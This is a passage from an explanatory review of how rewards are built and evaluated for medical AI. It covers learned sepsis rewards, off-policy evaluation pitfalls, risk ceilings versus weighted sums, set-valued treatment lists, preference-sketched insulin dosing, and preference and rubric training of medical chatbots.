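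The researchers checked the language model's grades against clinicians' grades on 150 summaries. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and penalises large disagreements most, was 0.910 between the language model and the clinicians and 0.917 among the clinicians. Exact agreement was 72% and 74%, respectively. The researchers then compared the learned reward with the hand-built ones across the 25,370 intensive-care stays. The table shows rank correlations between each stay's total reward and the patient's outcome.

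| Reward | Days without organ support (first 7) | Death in hospital | Vasopressor dose | Discharge destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from summaries | 0.48 | −0.57 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.64 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
| SOFA and lactate | 0.30 | −0.63 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| NEWS2 | 0.22 | −0.48 | −0.17 | 0.41 |
| Learned from shuffled grades | −0.06 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.02 |

The learned reward tracked recovery better than the survival reward did, but tracked death slightly less well. The comparison on deaths favors the survival reward, which is calculated from the deaths themselves. The learned reward's correlation of −0.57 with death is also stronger than it looks. About 15% of the patients died, and in such a group even a score that ranked every survivor above every patient who died would reach only about −0.62 if no two patients tied. A correlation of −0.57 means that,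 about 96% of the time, a randomly chosen survivor scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who died.

The learned reward also correlated with outcomes in 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. The researchers refitted it in Boston using only the variables that both hospitals recorded, then applied it in Amsterdam unchanged. It correlated more strongly than the survival reward with days free of organ support (0.74 versus 0.68), but less strongly with death (−0.69 versus −0.76). This is good evidence that the reward reflects something about recovery that is not specific to one hospital's records.

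### What the grades leave out

The high kappa shows that the language model applied the grading scheme much as clinicians did. The clinicians used the same scheme and summaries, so their agreement with the model can't show whether the scheme is good. The correlation between the reward and the discharge destination is also partly a result of the prompt, which told the model how to interpret the destination.

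The doctors who wrote the summaries knew how each stay had ended. If two patients receive the same sensible doses and one dies of an undetected clot, her stay gets a 1 or a 2, which lowers the fitted reward across her whole treatment. The grades therefore reflect the outcome, which depends on luck and how ill the patient was at the start, as well as on the care.

The scheme hardly reflects patients' own values. A rapid death that doctors might have prevented gets a 1, and a prolonged, expected one gets a 2. That ordering makes some sense for judging treatment, but many patients would rather die quickly than after weeks on a ventilator. Under the prompt, a move to hospice or comfort care also strongly favours a 3, the lowest grade for a survivor. A patient who refused further treatment and got the care she asked for would count as a poor result. Because the pairs compare different people,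 the reward can't represent one patient's priorities.

As described in the first section, a good drug can look lethal when doctors give it mostly to the sickest patients. The same problem can distort the reward. The network takes both the doses and the patient's condition as input, so it can lower the reward for a high dose even when the drug helped. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) found this kind of bias against aggressive treatment in learned sepsis policies and traced it to the link between mortality and how much treatment patients received.

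### How much of the policy result is arithmetic?

Tan and colleagues used the same algorithm to train a policy on each reward. To compare the policies, they measured how far each one's recommended doses were from the doses doctors gave, averaged this distance over each patient's stay, and checked whether patients with larger average distances did worse. They adjusted for age, other illnesses and several measures of severity at the start.

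For the policy trained on summaries, a one-standard-deviation increase in distance was associated with 0.84 fewer days free of organ support, compared with 0.62 fewer for the survival-trained policy. The association with death was about equally strong for both. The largest difference was in fluids. The same increase was associated with 61 mL more fluid per four-hour step for the summary-trained policy and 18 mL more for the survival-trained one. The researchers take this to mean that their policy achieves good results with less treatment.

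If a policy never recommends any drug, its distance from the doctors' care is the dose they gave. Larger distances would then necessarily go with more fluid and more vasopressor, even if the drugs had saved every patient who got them. Larger distances would probably also go with more deaths, because doctors give the most to the sickest patients. Two of the recovery measures have the same problem, because a day on vasopressors can't count as a day free of organ support, and the study counts a patient as in shock for as long as she receives vasopressors.

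The summary-trained policy is less extreme, recommending minimal treatment for milder cases and moderate fluids with some vasopressors for severe ones. But its doses are still low enough that part of the result could be mechanical, and the study's control, a policy that picks doses at random, suggests that this mechanical effect is large. A larger distance from the random policy went with 0.21 more days free of organ support and with shock ending 4.2 hours sooner. Neither confidence interval includes zero, although the researchers describe the random policy's associations as weak or inconsistent. For the summary-trained policy, a larger distance went with shock ending 7.8 hours later.

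Random doses contain no medical knowledge, so these associations must come from the doses that doctors gave. On a scale from 0 to 4, a random dose differs on average by 2 levels from no dose and by 1.2 levels from a middle dose. Untreated patients are common; in *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, doctors gave no vasopressor about 85% of the time. A large distance from the random policy is therefore often a sign that the patient needed little treatment.

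A direct test would be to run the same regression on a policy that always recommends the lowest dose. If the results matched those of the summary-trained policy, the regression would not show what that policy had learned. Luo (2025) re-examines sepsis policies under survival, SOFA and NEWS2 rewards in the thesis *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, and argues for routine comparison with simple rules like this one. Until someone makes that comparison, the fluid result in particular is weak evidence that the policy could spare patients treatment. Tan and colleagues describe all these results as associations, not effects.

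### Estimating what a new policy would do

The usual alternative is *off-policy evaluation*, which uses records made under one policy to estimate how another would have performed. The best-known method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the new policy recommends. For each decision, it divides the probability of the doctor's action under the new policy by its probability under the doctors' policy. A patient's weight is the product of these ratios.

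If the new policy always gives a dose that doctors chose half the time, half the records match on any one decision, and each match counts double. Over 18 decisions, only about one stay in 262,000 matches throughout, so a set of 25,370 stays would probably contain none. In practice, policies are partly random, so most patients get a small weight and a few get very large ones.

The *effective sample size* measures how much the estimate depends on a few heavily weighted patients. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99, the result is 198² / 9,900, or about 4. The estimate is about as reliable as an estimate from four equally weighted patients, although the table lists 100.

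The doctors' probabilities are also unknown, so another model has to estimate them. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) estimated the value of the same sepsis policies with four different models of doctors' behaviour. One of the policies gave no drugs at all and should score very badly, which made it a useful check on the method. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) explains how such a policy can score well. Doctors almost never withhold treatment from critically ill patients, so those patients' records get a weight near zero, and most of the deaths barely affect the estimate.

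Another approach, *fitted Q evaluation*, trains a model to predict the total reward from each state if doctors followed the new policy from then on. It avoids the huge weights but has to extrapolate where doctors rarely did what the policy recommends. *Doubly robust* methods start from such predictions and correct them with weighted records. According to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), these methods still depend on the effective sample size.

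Two methods of estimating a policy's value from the same medical records can give very different results. The sepsis study *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, November 2026) trained a language model to imitate doctors' doses, drew eight suggestions from it at each step and used a separate value model to choose among them. The reward was 1 for survival and −1 for death. On 500 test patients, the doubly robust estimate put this policy 0.214 above the doctors, and fitted Q evaluation also favoured it. But for a policy of random doses, the doubly robust estimate was −1.50, below the lowest possible value of −1, while fitted Q evaluation gave +0.40.

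The size of the main result is also hard to believe. With stays of average length, a gain of 0.214 would mean about 12 fewer deaths per 100 patients, in a group where 15 per 100 died. Fitted Q evaluation implies about 6 fewer. Pei and colleagues note that the effective sample size was low for every policy that differed from the doctors' behaviour. At a second hospital, in Beijing, the estimated gain shrank to 0.058, with a confidence interval that included zero.

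### Judging a policy by its own reward

Training a policy also produces an estimate of its value, which tends to be too high. The algorithm picks the actions with the highest estimated values, and when many estimates are uncertain, the highest are often overestimates. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, measured this inflation using data from a Korean stroke registry. Across about 450 training runs, the algorithms' own value estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from a separate fitted Q evaluation.

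A separate evaluation doesn't help if it scores policies by the same wrong reward. A policy trained to lower NEWS2 should do well when scored by NEWS2, but that is little evidence that patients would choose it. This is why Tan and colleagues compared their policies using recorded outcomes instead of the rewards used to train them. A fair test needs outcomes that were chosen beforehand and not used to build the reward, which rules out discharge destination in their case.

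Rhee also shows how a patient's initial condition can affect the result through the reward. Rhee studied drugs that prevent blood clots in 44,894 stroke patients, using a reward based mainly on disability after three months. When the reward also included a penalty for early worsening, the learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Rhee then predicted each patient's disability and early worsening from information recorded before treatment and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted results. The advantage fell to 0.0025, which could easily be chance.

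Subtracting a prediction made before treatment lowers a patient's score by the same amount whatever the policy does. A perfect evaluation would have found the same advantage before and after the subtraction, so the drop suggests that milder illness, rather than better treatment, had raised the first estimate. Part of the drop may have other causes. The new reward also left out extra terms for death and very good recovery, and Rhee estimates that the subtraction could remove about a quarter of a real effect. Even the original advantage was equivalent to only about 0.06 points on a disability scale from 0 to 6.

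### The AI Clinician and tests with doctors

Most of these problems came up in the debate over the "AI Clinician", the best-known system of this kind. Komorowski and colleagues published it in 2018 as a policy for giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis. It learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, sorted their conditions into 750 groups and chose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours. The reward was survival to 90 days. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) reports the study's findings that the policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions and that mortality was lowest among patients whose treatment was close to what the policy recommended.

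The second finding has the same weakness as Tan and colleagues' regression, since patients who receive unusual doses are often those who are not responding. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a different criticism of the first finding, made in 2019. Among very ill patients, the usual treatments have reliably poor results, while a rare treatment may look excellent by chance because only a few patients had it. For example, suppose 40% of patients survive on each of 25 doses, and doctors tried 24 of those doses on only five patients each. There is an 89% chance that, for at least one of the 24, four or more of the five patients survived. A system that chose doses by these survival rates would recommend that dose for the sickest patients.

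*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) is the developers' reply to another group of critics, Jeter and colleagues. The developers saw no sign that their evaluation favoured the least sick patients, and argued that their method for calculating confidence limits was among the best available. They also acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is very difficult.

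More analysis of the same records is unlikely to settle the argument, because they don't show what would have happened under doses that doctors didn't give. A 2020 review by Liu and colleagues found no prospective evaluation of any reinforcement learning system in intensive care. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* later tested how the AI Clinician's suggestions affected doctors' prescriptions in 24 patient scenarios, but such an experiment can't show whether patients benefit. The 2026 sepsis policies from Tan and colleagues and from Pei and colleagues both rely on past records.

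Prospective evidence is more advanced for systems that detect sepsis. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of the TREWS alert across more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. The study compared prompt and late responses, so other differences between those patients may explain some of the gap. The alert also doesn't recommend a dose.

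Tan and colleagues propose testing their policy through silent deployment, in which the system runs on current patients' data without showing its advice to anyone. This would show whether the system works on live data and how often it recommends something a doctor would consider dangerous. A trial in which some doctors see the advice and others don't would be needed to find out whether patients do better with it.

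## How can a preference guide treatment without overriding safety?

The sepsis rewards in the last section each reduce a patient's condition and treatment to one number. If the patient's preferences go into the same number, a strong enough preference can outweigh a serious risk. To prevent this, designers can keep two scores for each treatment, one for how well it suits the patient and one for its risk of serious harm. They then need a rule for combining the two.

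### Four rules and four treatments

Suppose a patient can have one of four treatments. Each treatment has a score from 0 to 1 for how well it fits her preferences, which might use preference weights estimated from a questionnaire. The score excludes serious harm, which has its own column.

| Treatment | Risk of serious harm | Preference score | Preference − 5 × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0% | 0.9 | 0.65 |
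| B | 2.8% | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| C | 2.0% | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| D | 1.8% | 0.3 | 0.21 |

A *weighted sum* subtracts a multiple of the risk from the preference score. With a multiplier of 5, each percentage point of risk lowers the score by 0.05. Any risk is acceptable under this rule if the patient gains enough in return, and the multiplier sets how much is enough. Option A scores highest with a multiplier below about 9.1, B between about 9.1 and 12.5, C between 12.5 and 150, and D above 150. Unless the multiplier comes from the patient's own answers, a designer who picks 5 instead of 10 is deciding how much risk she will take.

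A *risk ceiling* excludes every treatment whose risk exceeds a fixed level, and the patient gets her favourite among the rest. With a ceiling of 3%, she gets B. She may accept any risk below the ceiling for even a small gain, but she may not exceed it for any gain, however large. If the hospital sets the ceiling, it overrules her judgement about A. If she sets it herself, for example through the threshold technique described earlier, the rule enforces her own limit.

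*Strict priority for safety*, which researchers call a lexicographic rule, picks the option with the lowest risk and uses preferences only to break ties. Here it picks D, so the patient gives up half of C's preference score to avoid 0.2 percentage points of risk. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a theoretical paper on such rules, explains that they assume any improvement in the first priority, however small, outweighs even a large improvement in the second. Under this rule, the patient cannot accept extra risk in exchange for a benefit. Some developers of medical language models use a related safety veto in training.

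The last rule gives her a *free choice among nearly equal risks*. If "nearly equal" means within half a percentage point of the lowest risk, she can choose between C and D, and she picks C. But the limit depends on which treatments are available, so adding one she doesn't want can rule out the one she would have chosen. Suppose a fifth treatment has a risk of 1.4% and a preference score of 0.1. The limit falls from 2.3% to 1.9%, which rules out C and leaves her with D.

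Real risk estimates are much less certain than the ones in the table. If 28 of 1,000 patients on treatment B had a serious harm, the true risk could plausibly be from about 2% to 4%, so B might be above the ceiling. Strict priority is even more sensitive to such errors. A trial would need roughly 73,000 patients on each of C and D to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2.0% and 1.8%. With fewer patients, chance could easily determine which treatment looks safer, and the patient's clear preference for C would still not affect the choice.

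Designers also have to decide which outcomes count as safety. *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Lei and Qu, 2026) cites a 1997 study in which 73% of patients on SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants, reported sexual side effects, compared with 14% on bupropion. Some patients may refuse SSRIs for this reason, while others may hardly mind. If designers cap the risk of these effects, patients' views don't affect the limit. Including the effects in the preference score instead would take those views into account, but a policy might then recommend a drug that most patients would stop taking.

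### A ceiling on whose risk?

In the example, the ceiling applied to one patient, but many methods apply it to the average over all patients. *Policy learning under constraint* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, PLUC, for deciding whom to treat. PLUC looks for the policy with the best average outcome among those that raise the probability of an adverse event by no more than a set amount, compared with treating nobody.

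A limit on average risk can still allow large risks to individual patients. Suppose the limit is 3 percentage points of added risk, and treatment adds 1 point for half the patients and 5 points for the other half. Treating everyone adds 3 points on average, so the policy meets the limit, even though half the patients exceed it and nobody has asked whether they accept that.

PLUC also shows that a limit on risk is closely related to a weighted sum. Its algorithm penalises excess risk, tries several penalty sizes, and keeps the best resulting policy that meets the limit. If none does, it recommends treating nobody. The tests used synthetic data.

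Under a limit on total risk, such as 6% over three stages of treatment, a policy could take all of the risk at the first stage. *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls* (Liu and Wang, 2022) instead sets a separate limit for each stage. The method is motivated by chronic illnesses such as type 2 diabetes, where aggressive treatment tends to work better but causes more acute adverse events.

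Lei and Qu compared a ceiling with a weighted sum on the same two sets of past records. The first set covered 3,683 courses of antidepressant treatment, each with two decisions among four types of drug. The outcome was the fall in a depression score that runs from 0 to 27, and the risk burden counted new diagnoses of twelve kinds of side effect, such as insomnia and diabetes. The second set covered 16,265 sepsis patients. The outcome was the fall in the SOFA score, and the risk burden measured low blood pressure and high lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen. They set the ceiling to limit the average burden to 85% of its level in the records.

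The researchers looked at patients who did unusually badly or well, rather than at average outcomes. The table gives the tenth percentile for depression, where one patient in ten did at least that badly, and the ninetieth percentile for sepsis, where one in ten did at least that well.

| Rule | Depression: improvement | Depression: risk burden | Sepsis: improvement | Sepsis: risk burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
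| Benefit only | −3.59 | 0.164 | 4.95 | 0.215 |
| Weighted sum | −4.12 | 0.151 | 4.89 | 0.208 |
| Risk ceiling | −6.53 | 0.293 | 5.06 | 0.199 |

The ceiling gave the best result on both measures in the sepsis records but the worst on both in the depression records, where its risk burden was nearly twice that of the rule that ignored risk. Small numbers may explain this, because the estimates use only patients who happened to receive both recommended drugs. If all 16 possible drug sequences were equally common, that would be about 70 of the 1,105 test patients, and the worst-off tenth would be about seven people.

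Training a policy with a risk ceiling also doesn't guarantee that the finished policy will stay under it. In one of Lei and Qu's simulations, the ceiling cut the average risk burden by 11% to 16% compared with the benefit-only rule, but the policy stayed within its limits in only 11% to 21% of runs. A hospital that wants to be sure the ceiling holds would have to measure the policy's risk on separate data before using the policy.

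### Strict priority over a series of decisions

Strict priority is easy to apply to a list of four treatments but harder to learn over many steps. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms for learning it and proves that they converge. Among the policies that maximise the first reward, the algorithms find one that maximises the second. In medicine, exact ties in estimated risk would be rare, so the second reward would seldom matter. One solution is to treat all options below a risk threshold as equally safe, which turns strict priority into a risk ceiling.

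With thresholds, however, the usual way of working backwards can fail. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) point out in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that the Bellman equation doesn't apply. Q-learning uses this equation to calculate the value of a decision from the value of the patient's next state. Suppose, for example, that each patient may take 3 percentage points of risk in total, and that of two patients in the same condition, one has already used 2.5 points and the other 0.5. A system that sees only their current condition can't tell them apart, even though they may need different treatments. The designer can add the risk already taken to the state, but then the system needs enough data for every combination of condition and past risk.

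### Showing several treatments

A system can also leave the final choice to people. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system trained to list every treatment whose expected result is close to the best. The clinician and patient choose from the list, weighing factors the reward leaves out, such as side effects, cost and the patient's preferences. This kind of rule, called a *set-valued policy*, works like the free choice in the example, except that it measures closeness by the reward instead of the risk of harm.

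Let V* be the best expected total reward from a patient's current state, and let ζ (zeta) be the margin the designer allows. The policy is near-optimal if, in every state,

worst expected reward from following the lists ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*

With a margin of 5%, a patient whose best expected reward is 80 must still have an expected reward of at least 76, whichever listed treatments she and her doctors choose. The margin is a proportion because a fixed loss of 4 points would matter much more to a patient whose best expected reward is only 10.

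The simplest way to build the lists is to include each treatment that comes within 5% of the best, assuming that all later decisions are perfect. But later decisions also come from lists, so the losses can compound. If the only reward comes at the end and people choose an option 5% below the best at each of 18 steps, the patient ends up with 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%, of the best expected reward. Tang and colleagues therefore assume the least favourable listed choice at every later step when they decide what to list now, which keeps the total expected loss across all decisions within 5%. They prove that this works when rewards are never negative and a patient can't return to an earlier state. Patients do sometimes return to an earlier condition, but including the time in the state makes each visit a different state.

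The researchers applied the method to past records of 20,940 sepsis patients, with 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death in hospital. With a margin of 5%, half the states had more than one listed option. By one off-policy estimate, the set-valued policy was worth 84.3, compared with 91.6 for the best single-treatment policy and 73.1 for the doctors' decisions. A second estimate was 89.7 for the set-valued policy and 92.2 for the single-treatment policy.

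"Near-equivalent" treatments can still differ in ways patients would care about. On this scale, a value of 91.6 corresponds to about 96% of patients surviving. A 5% margin allows the value to fall to 87.0, or about 93.5% survival, which means roughly two more deaths per 100 patients. Many people would want to know that before choosing the cheaper or more comfortable option. The estimates also have the weaknesses of off-policy evaluation described in the last section. Tang and colleagues report that 2,801 of the 4,189 test records were usable, but this count doesn't show whether a few heavily weighted patients dominated the result.

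Surprisingly, the system often considered very high doses of both fluids and vasopressors nearly equivalent to no treatment. The researchers suggest that some patients are so ill that their outcomes are similar either way. But doctors give the highest doses mostly to the sickest patients, so a useful treatment could also look no better than none in the records. A clinician who saw both options on a list would need to know which explanation was right.

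The definition also fails when the expected reward is negative, as it is for patients more likely to die than survive. If the best treatment has a value of −20, the threshold is 0.95 × −20 = −19, which even that treatment does not reach. The algorithm then goes back to assuming the single best action, so the method offers little choice to the patients with the worst outlook. Some of them may care more about comfort than a slightly better chance of survival.

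A different kind of list includes every treatment that the data can't rule out as the best. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) calculates a range of plausible average outcomes for each treatment. A treatment stays on the list if the upper end of its range is at least as high as the highest lower end among all the treatments. If plausible survival is 80–90% for one treatment, 76–86% for a second and 60–79% for a third, the first two stay on the list.

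Under this rule, a treatment can stay on the list because doctors know little about it. A new drug with a plausible survival rate of 50–95% would also qualify. It would be listed because it might be the best, but the patient may think it is about as good as the others. Showing each treatment's survival range beside its name would make this misunderstanding less likely.

How well the lists work depends on how the researchers estimate the ranges. In their simulation, there were four possible treatments, and two were equally good for some patients. With a simple regression model that suited the data, the list contained exactly those two treatments for 81% of such patients. With a more flexible method, it did so for only 31%, and the average list contained 2.6 treatments.

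The study also used 18,538 records of ovarian stimulation for in-vitro fertilisation, with six levels of hormone dose. For these, the researchers built the lists using a related method with an adjustable level of caution. As they made it less cautious, the high doses dropped off the lists first and the middle doses stayed. A doctor can then pick the lowest listed dose to reduce the risk of ovarian hyperstimulation, a complication of the hormones. The reward left out this risk because the system was designed only to increase the number of follicles.

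Both kinds of list limit what a patient may choose. Templin and colleagues point out that a near-optimal set lets people choose between roughly equivalent options but excludes any that score clearly worse. If the score is survival, a patient who would accept a shorter life to avoid a ventilator won't find her preferred option on the list.

### Drawing a reward under a glucose record

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin every day and usually aim to keep their blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low glucose within hours, while frequent high glucose damages nerves and blood vessels over years. Patients also have information that a controller lacks, such as when they usually eat.

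Emerson and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, developed a method called PAINT that learns from such patients. It has three steps:

1. The patient looks at a past glucose record and draws a curve under it, high where she was happy with what happened and low where she was not.
2. A reward model learns to predict the height of the curve from the record, so that it can score data she hasn't labelled.
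3. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains a dosing policy on those scores while keeping its doses close to those of a policy trained for safety. A slider sets how strongly the patient's preferences count.

Sketching a reward curve provides much more information than choosing between two clips. If a sensor takes a reading every five minutes, the curve assigns a reward to each of the day's 288 readings and shows how much better one moment was than another. But the patient has to use the scale consistently. If she draws the curve higher when she is in a good mood, the model may learn her mood as well as her goals.

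The trade-off in the third step can be written in a simplified form. In each state, the policy chooses the dose that maximises

λ × Q(dose) − (dose − safe dose)²

Here Q is the total reward the patient's sketches predict after that dose, and λ (lambda) is the slider. At λ = 0, the policy gives the safe dose. If each extra unit of insulin raises Q by 0.4, the best dose is 0.2λ units above the safe one, so λ = 1 adds 0.2 units and λ = 5 adds 1 unit. RLHF for language models uses a similar penalty.

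In this form, the method is a weighted sum that uses distance from the safe dose as a proxy for risk. Distance is a poor measure of harm because the same change in dose can be trivial or dangerous. If one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, an extra unit could take her from 250 to 200 or from 100 to a dangerously low 50, and the penalty would be the same. The formula also has no absolute limit, so a designer who wants one has to cap the slider or the change in dose.

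Emerson and colleagues compared PAINT with a commercial insulin controller on simulated patients. PAINT reduced glycaemic risk, a score that penalises both high and low glucose, by 15%, which appears to be an average over three glucose goals. It did worse than the controller when the target was 160 mg/dL. That target is only 20 mg/dL below the top of the usual range, and it may also have pulled the policy further from its safe reference than the other goals did.

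Patients can also label doses instead of glucose levels. Someone who always eats lunch at noon could give a high reward to insulin taken shortly beforehand, which teaches the policy to act before her glucose rises. With such labels, time in range after meals rose by 10%. Labels that showed how to respond to certain device errors reduced the variance in glucose after those errors by 1.6%.

The researchers also report that the benefits held when they added mistakes to the labels, reduced the number of labelled samples and let the simulated patients' responses vary over time. Random mistakes should matter less as the number of labels grows, because they tend to cancel out. A consistent mistake is more dangerous. A patient who doesn't feel her lows might draw a high curve through all of them, and more sketches would only strengthen the model's inference that she wanted low glucose. The safe reference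 policy would then be her main protection.

That protection is only as good as the reference policy. If the policy gives a particular patient too much insulin at night, staying close to it preserves the error. The evidence for PAINT also comes from just three virtual patients. Emerson's earlier study of offline learning for insulin dosing used 30, according to the University of Bristol's *Cohort 2 student Harry publishes in the Journal of Biomedical Informatics*.

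Preset functions, not people, generated the curves in the PAINT experiments, for example by giving a higher reward the closer glucose was to a target. The experiments therefore show that the method can recover a consistent goal from its labels, but not that patients can draw curves that express what they want. Patients may struggle because insulin acts over several hours, so they may reward the wrong dose. A study could test how well patients express their goals by asking them to label the same week twice and then choose between the policies trained on each set of labels.

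Preferences can also make an existing policy safer. *PREFINE* starts with a policy trained to maximise reward and fine-tunes it on comparisons between safer and less safe behaviour. It reduced constraint violations and catastrophic failures by more than 60% while keeping the original behaviour largely intact, but the tests weren't medical.

### Staying within the records

Without a trusted reference policy, designers can use the records to judge what is safe. The methods in earlier sections penalise doses that doctors rarely gave. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this isn't enough, because a series of ordinary doses can still lead a patient into a condition that the records hardly cover. The model's predictions are then unreliable even if the next dose is a common one.

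Their method, OGSRL, learns a boundary around the combinations of patient condition and dose that appear in the records. It then looks for the policy that earns the highest reward within two kinds of limit. The first restricts how often the policy is expected to cross the boundary. The second restricts unsafe physical conditions, such as very low blood pressure. The second kind is necessary because a harmful treatment can fall well inside the boundary if doctors often gave it. Like PLUC's ceiling, these limits apply to an average over patients, so they don't protect each individual.

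On past sepsis records, OGSRL cut estimated mortality by 78% compared with the doctors' decisions and raised the reward by 51%. The mortality figure is hard to believe. Among Tang and colleagues' sepsis patients, who came from the same database, 13.8% died in hospital. A 78% reduction would bring that down to about 3%, even though doctors were already using the same drugs. Errors in the model that predicts how patients respond are a more likely explanation than a real reduction of that size.

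The method's theoretical guarantee also needs checking. Yan and colleagues give a formula for how many records are enough to keep the policy within the boundary with high probability. For a sampling-error margin of one percentage point and 99% confidence in the boundary, the formula requires only 16 records. A standard bound requires about 23,000 to estimate a single proportion that precisely, and mapping dozens of clinical variables should be harder.

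## How are medical language models trained on clinicians' judgements?

The systems in the last section recommend doses or treatments, and researchers judge them by what happens to real or simulated patients. Training a medical chatbot usually depends instead on what readers think of its answers. If a man asks a chatbot about his chest pain, a doctor who reads the answer can tell whether it is accurate and whether it advises him to call an ambulance, but not whether he called one or was having a heart attack.

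This makes training easier in one respect. A developer can have a chatbot write eight answers to the same question and score them all without putting anyone at risk, while hospitals can't try out doses on patients. But nothing in the data can show that the judges are wrong. Hospital records at least contain the deaths and recoveries that followed a treatment. If doctors overrate a drug, a chatbot trained on their judgements will overrate it too.

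### Learning from comparisons

Clinical chatbots usually start as general language models. *Med42-v2* (2024), for example, describes models built by training Meta's Llama 3 on medical instruction data, followed by several rounds of preference training. The standard method for preference training is RLHF, which trains the chatbot to score highly on a reward model fitted to judges' comparisons.

A single score doesn't show why one answer beat another. In *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a reward model to score qualities such as accuracy and diagnostic reasoning separately. For every question and quality, the training data contain a good, a medium and a poor answer, and Bradley–Terry penalties push the scores into that order. The chatbot's reward is the sum of the scores. However,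 a language model produced these comparisons by scoring answers against criteria that another language model had written.

The resulting chatbot scored 62.7 out of 100 on HealthBench, a medical test from OpenAI, and 44.7 on its hardest questions. Jin and colleagues report improvements of 45% and 85% over the original model. These must be relative changes, because a model can't reach 44.7 by gaining 85 points, so the original scores were about 43 and 24.

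*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on a property of the RLHF goal, which is the average reward minus β times the drift from the starting model. The ideal chatbot for that goal takes the starting model's probability for each answer, q, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If p is the new probability, the reward must therefore be

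r = β × log(p / q) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log(p_A / q_A) − log(p_B / q_B))))

Training adjusts the chatbot's own probabilities to make the judges' choices as likely as possible. Suppose the chatbot has become twice as likely as the starting model to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the other. The logarithms of these two ratios differ by 1.39. With β at 1, the formula gives the judge's choice a probability of 80%, but with β at 0.1, only 53%. A small β therefore lets the chatbot move much further from the starting model before it fits a clear preference.

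DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, but it learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. If training introduces a new fault that appears in none of those pairs, no judge will have marked it down.

### Clinicians as the source of comparisons

CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, collected judgements directly from 241 clinicians in 22 specialties for its MOOVE-CHUV project. The clinicians wrote more than 3,700 vignettes, short descriptions of realistic cases, and contributed more than 12,500 evaluations. The hospital used this material to train and assess a 70-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1 Meditron-3-CHUV. *Keeping humans in the loop* (Carra, 2026), a talk about the project, gives slightly lower totals, probably from an earlier count. It also lists reasons for a hospital to have its own model, including patients' privacy, local practice and independence from vendors.

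According to CHUV, the trained model improved significantly on its base version in 11 areas, including safety, fairness and clarity, and performed about as well as leading commercial systems. The hospital's announcement gives no scores, so readers can't judge the size of the improvement. The model was both trained and assessed on the clinicians' judgements, so it may have improved partly by learning what this group likes. A hospital may want that, but clinicians elsewhere might see less improvement. A preferred answer may also be unsafe, as *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer* found using the same evaluation platform.

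### Scoring answers against a rubric

Clinicians have to spend time on every pair of answers they compare. A physician can instead write one *rubric* for a question, a list of what a good answer should contain, and a language model can then check any number of answers against it.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a large source of such criteria. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries positive or negative points (*EvidenceAgentBench*, 2026). For example, an answer might gain points for advising an ambulance and lose them for inventing a dose. The language model GPT-4.1 checks each answer against the criteria.

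Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train models as well as to test them. In one version, the reward is

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a listed pitfall has a weight of 0.9. Suppose the rubric for the chest-pain question has one criterion of each kind. Advising the man to call an ambulance is essential, asking about other symptoms is important, explaining the likely tests is optional, and the pitfall is telling him he has probably pulled a muscle.

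An answer that meets every criterion except the ambulance advice scores (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9 = 0.66. An answer that advises an ambulance and avoids the pitfall, but meets no other criterion, scores (1.0 + 0.9) / 2.9 = 0.66. Training would reward both answers equally, although only the second tells the man to call an ambulance.

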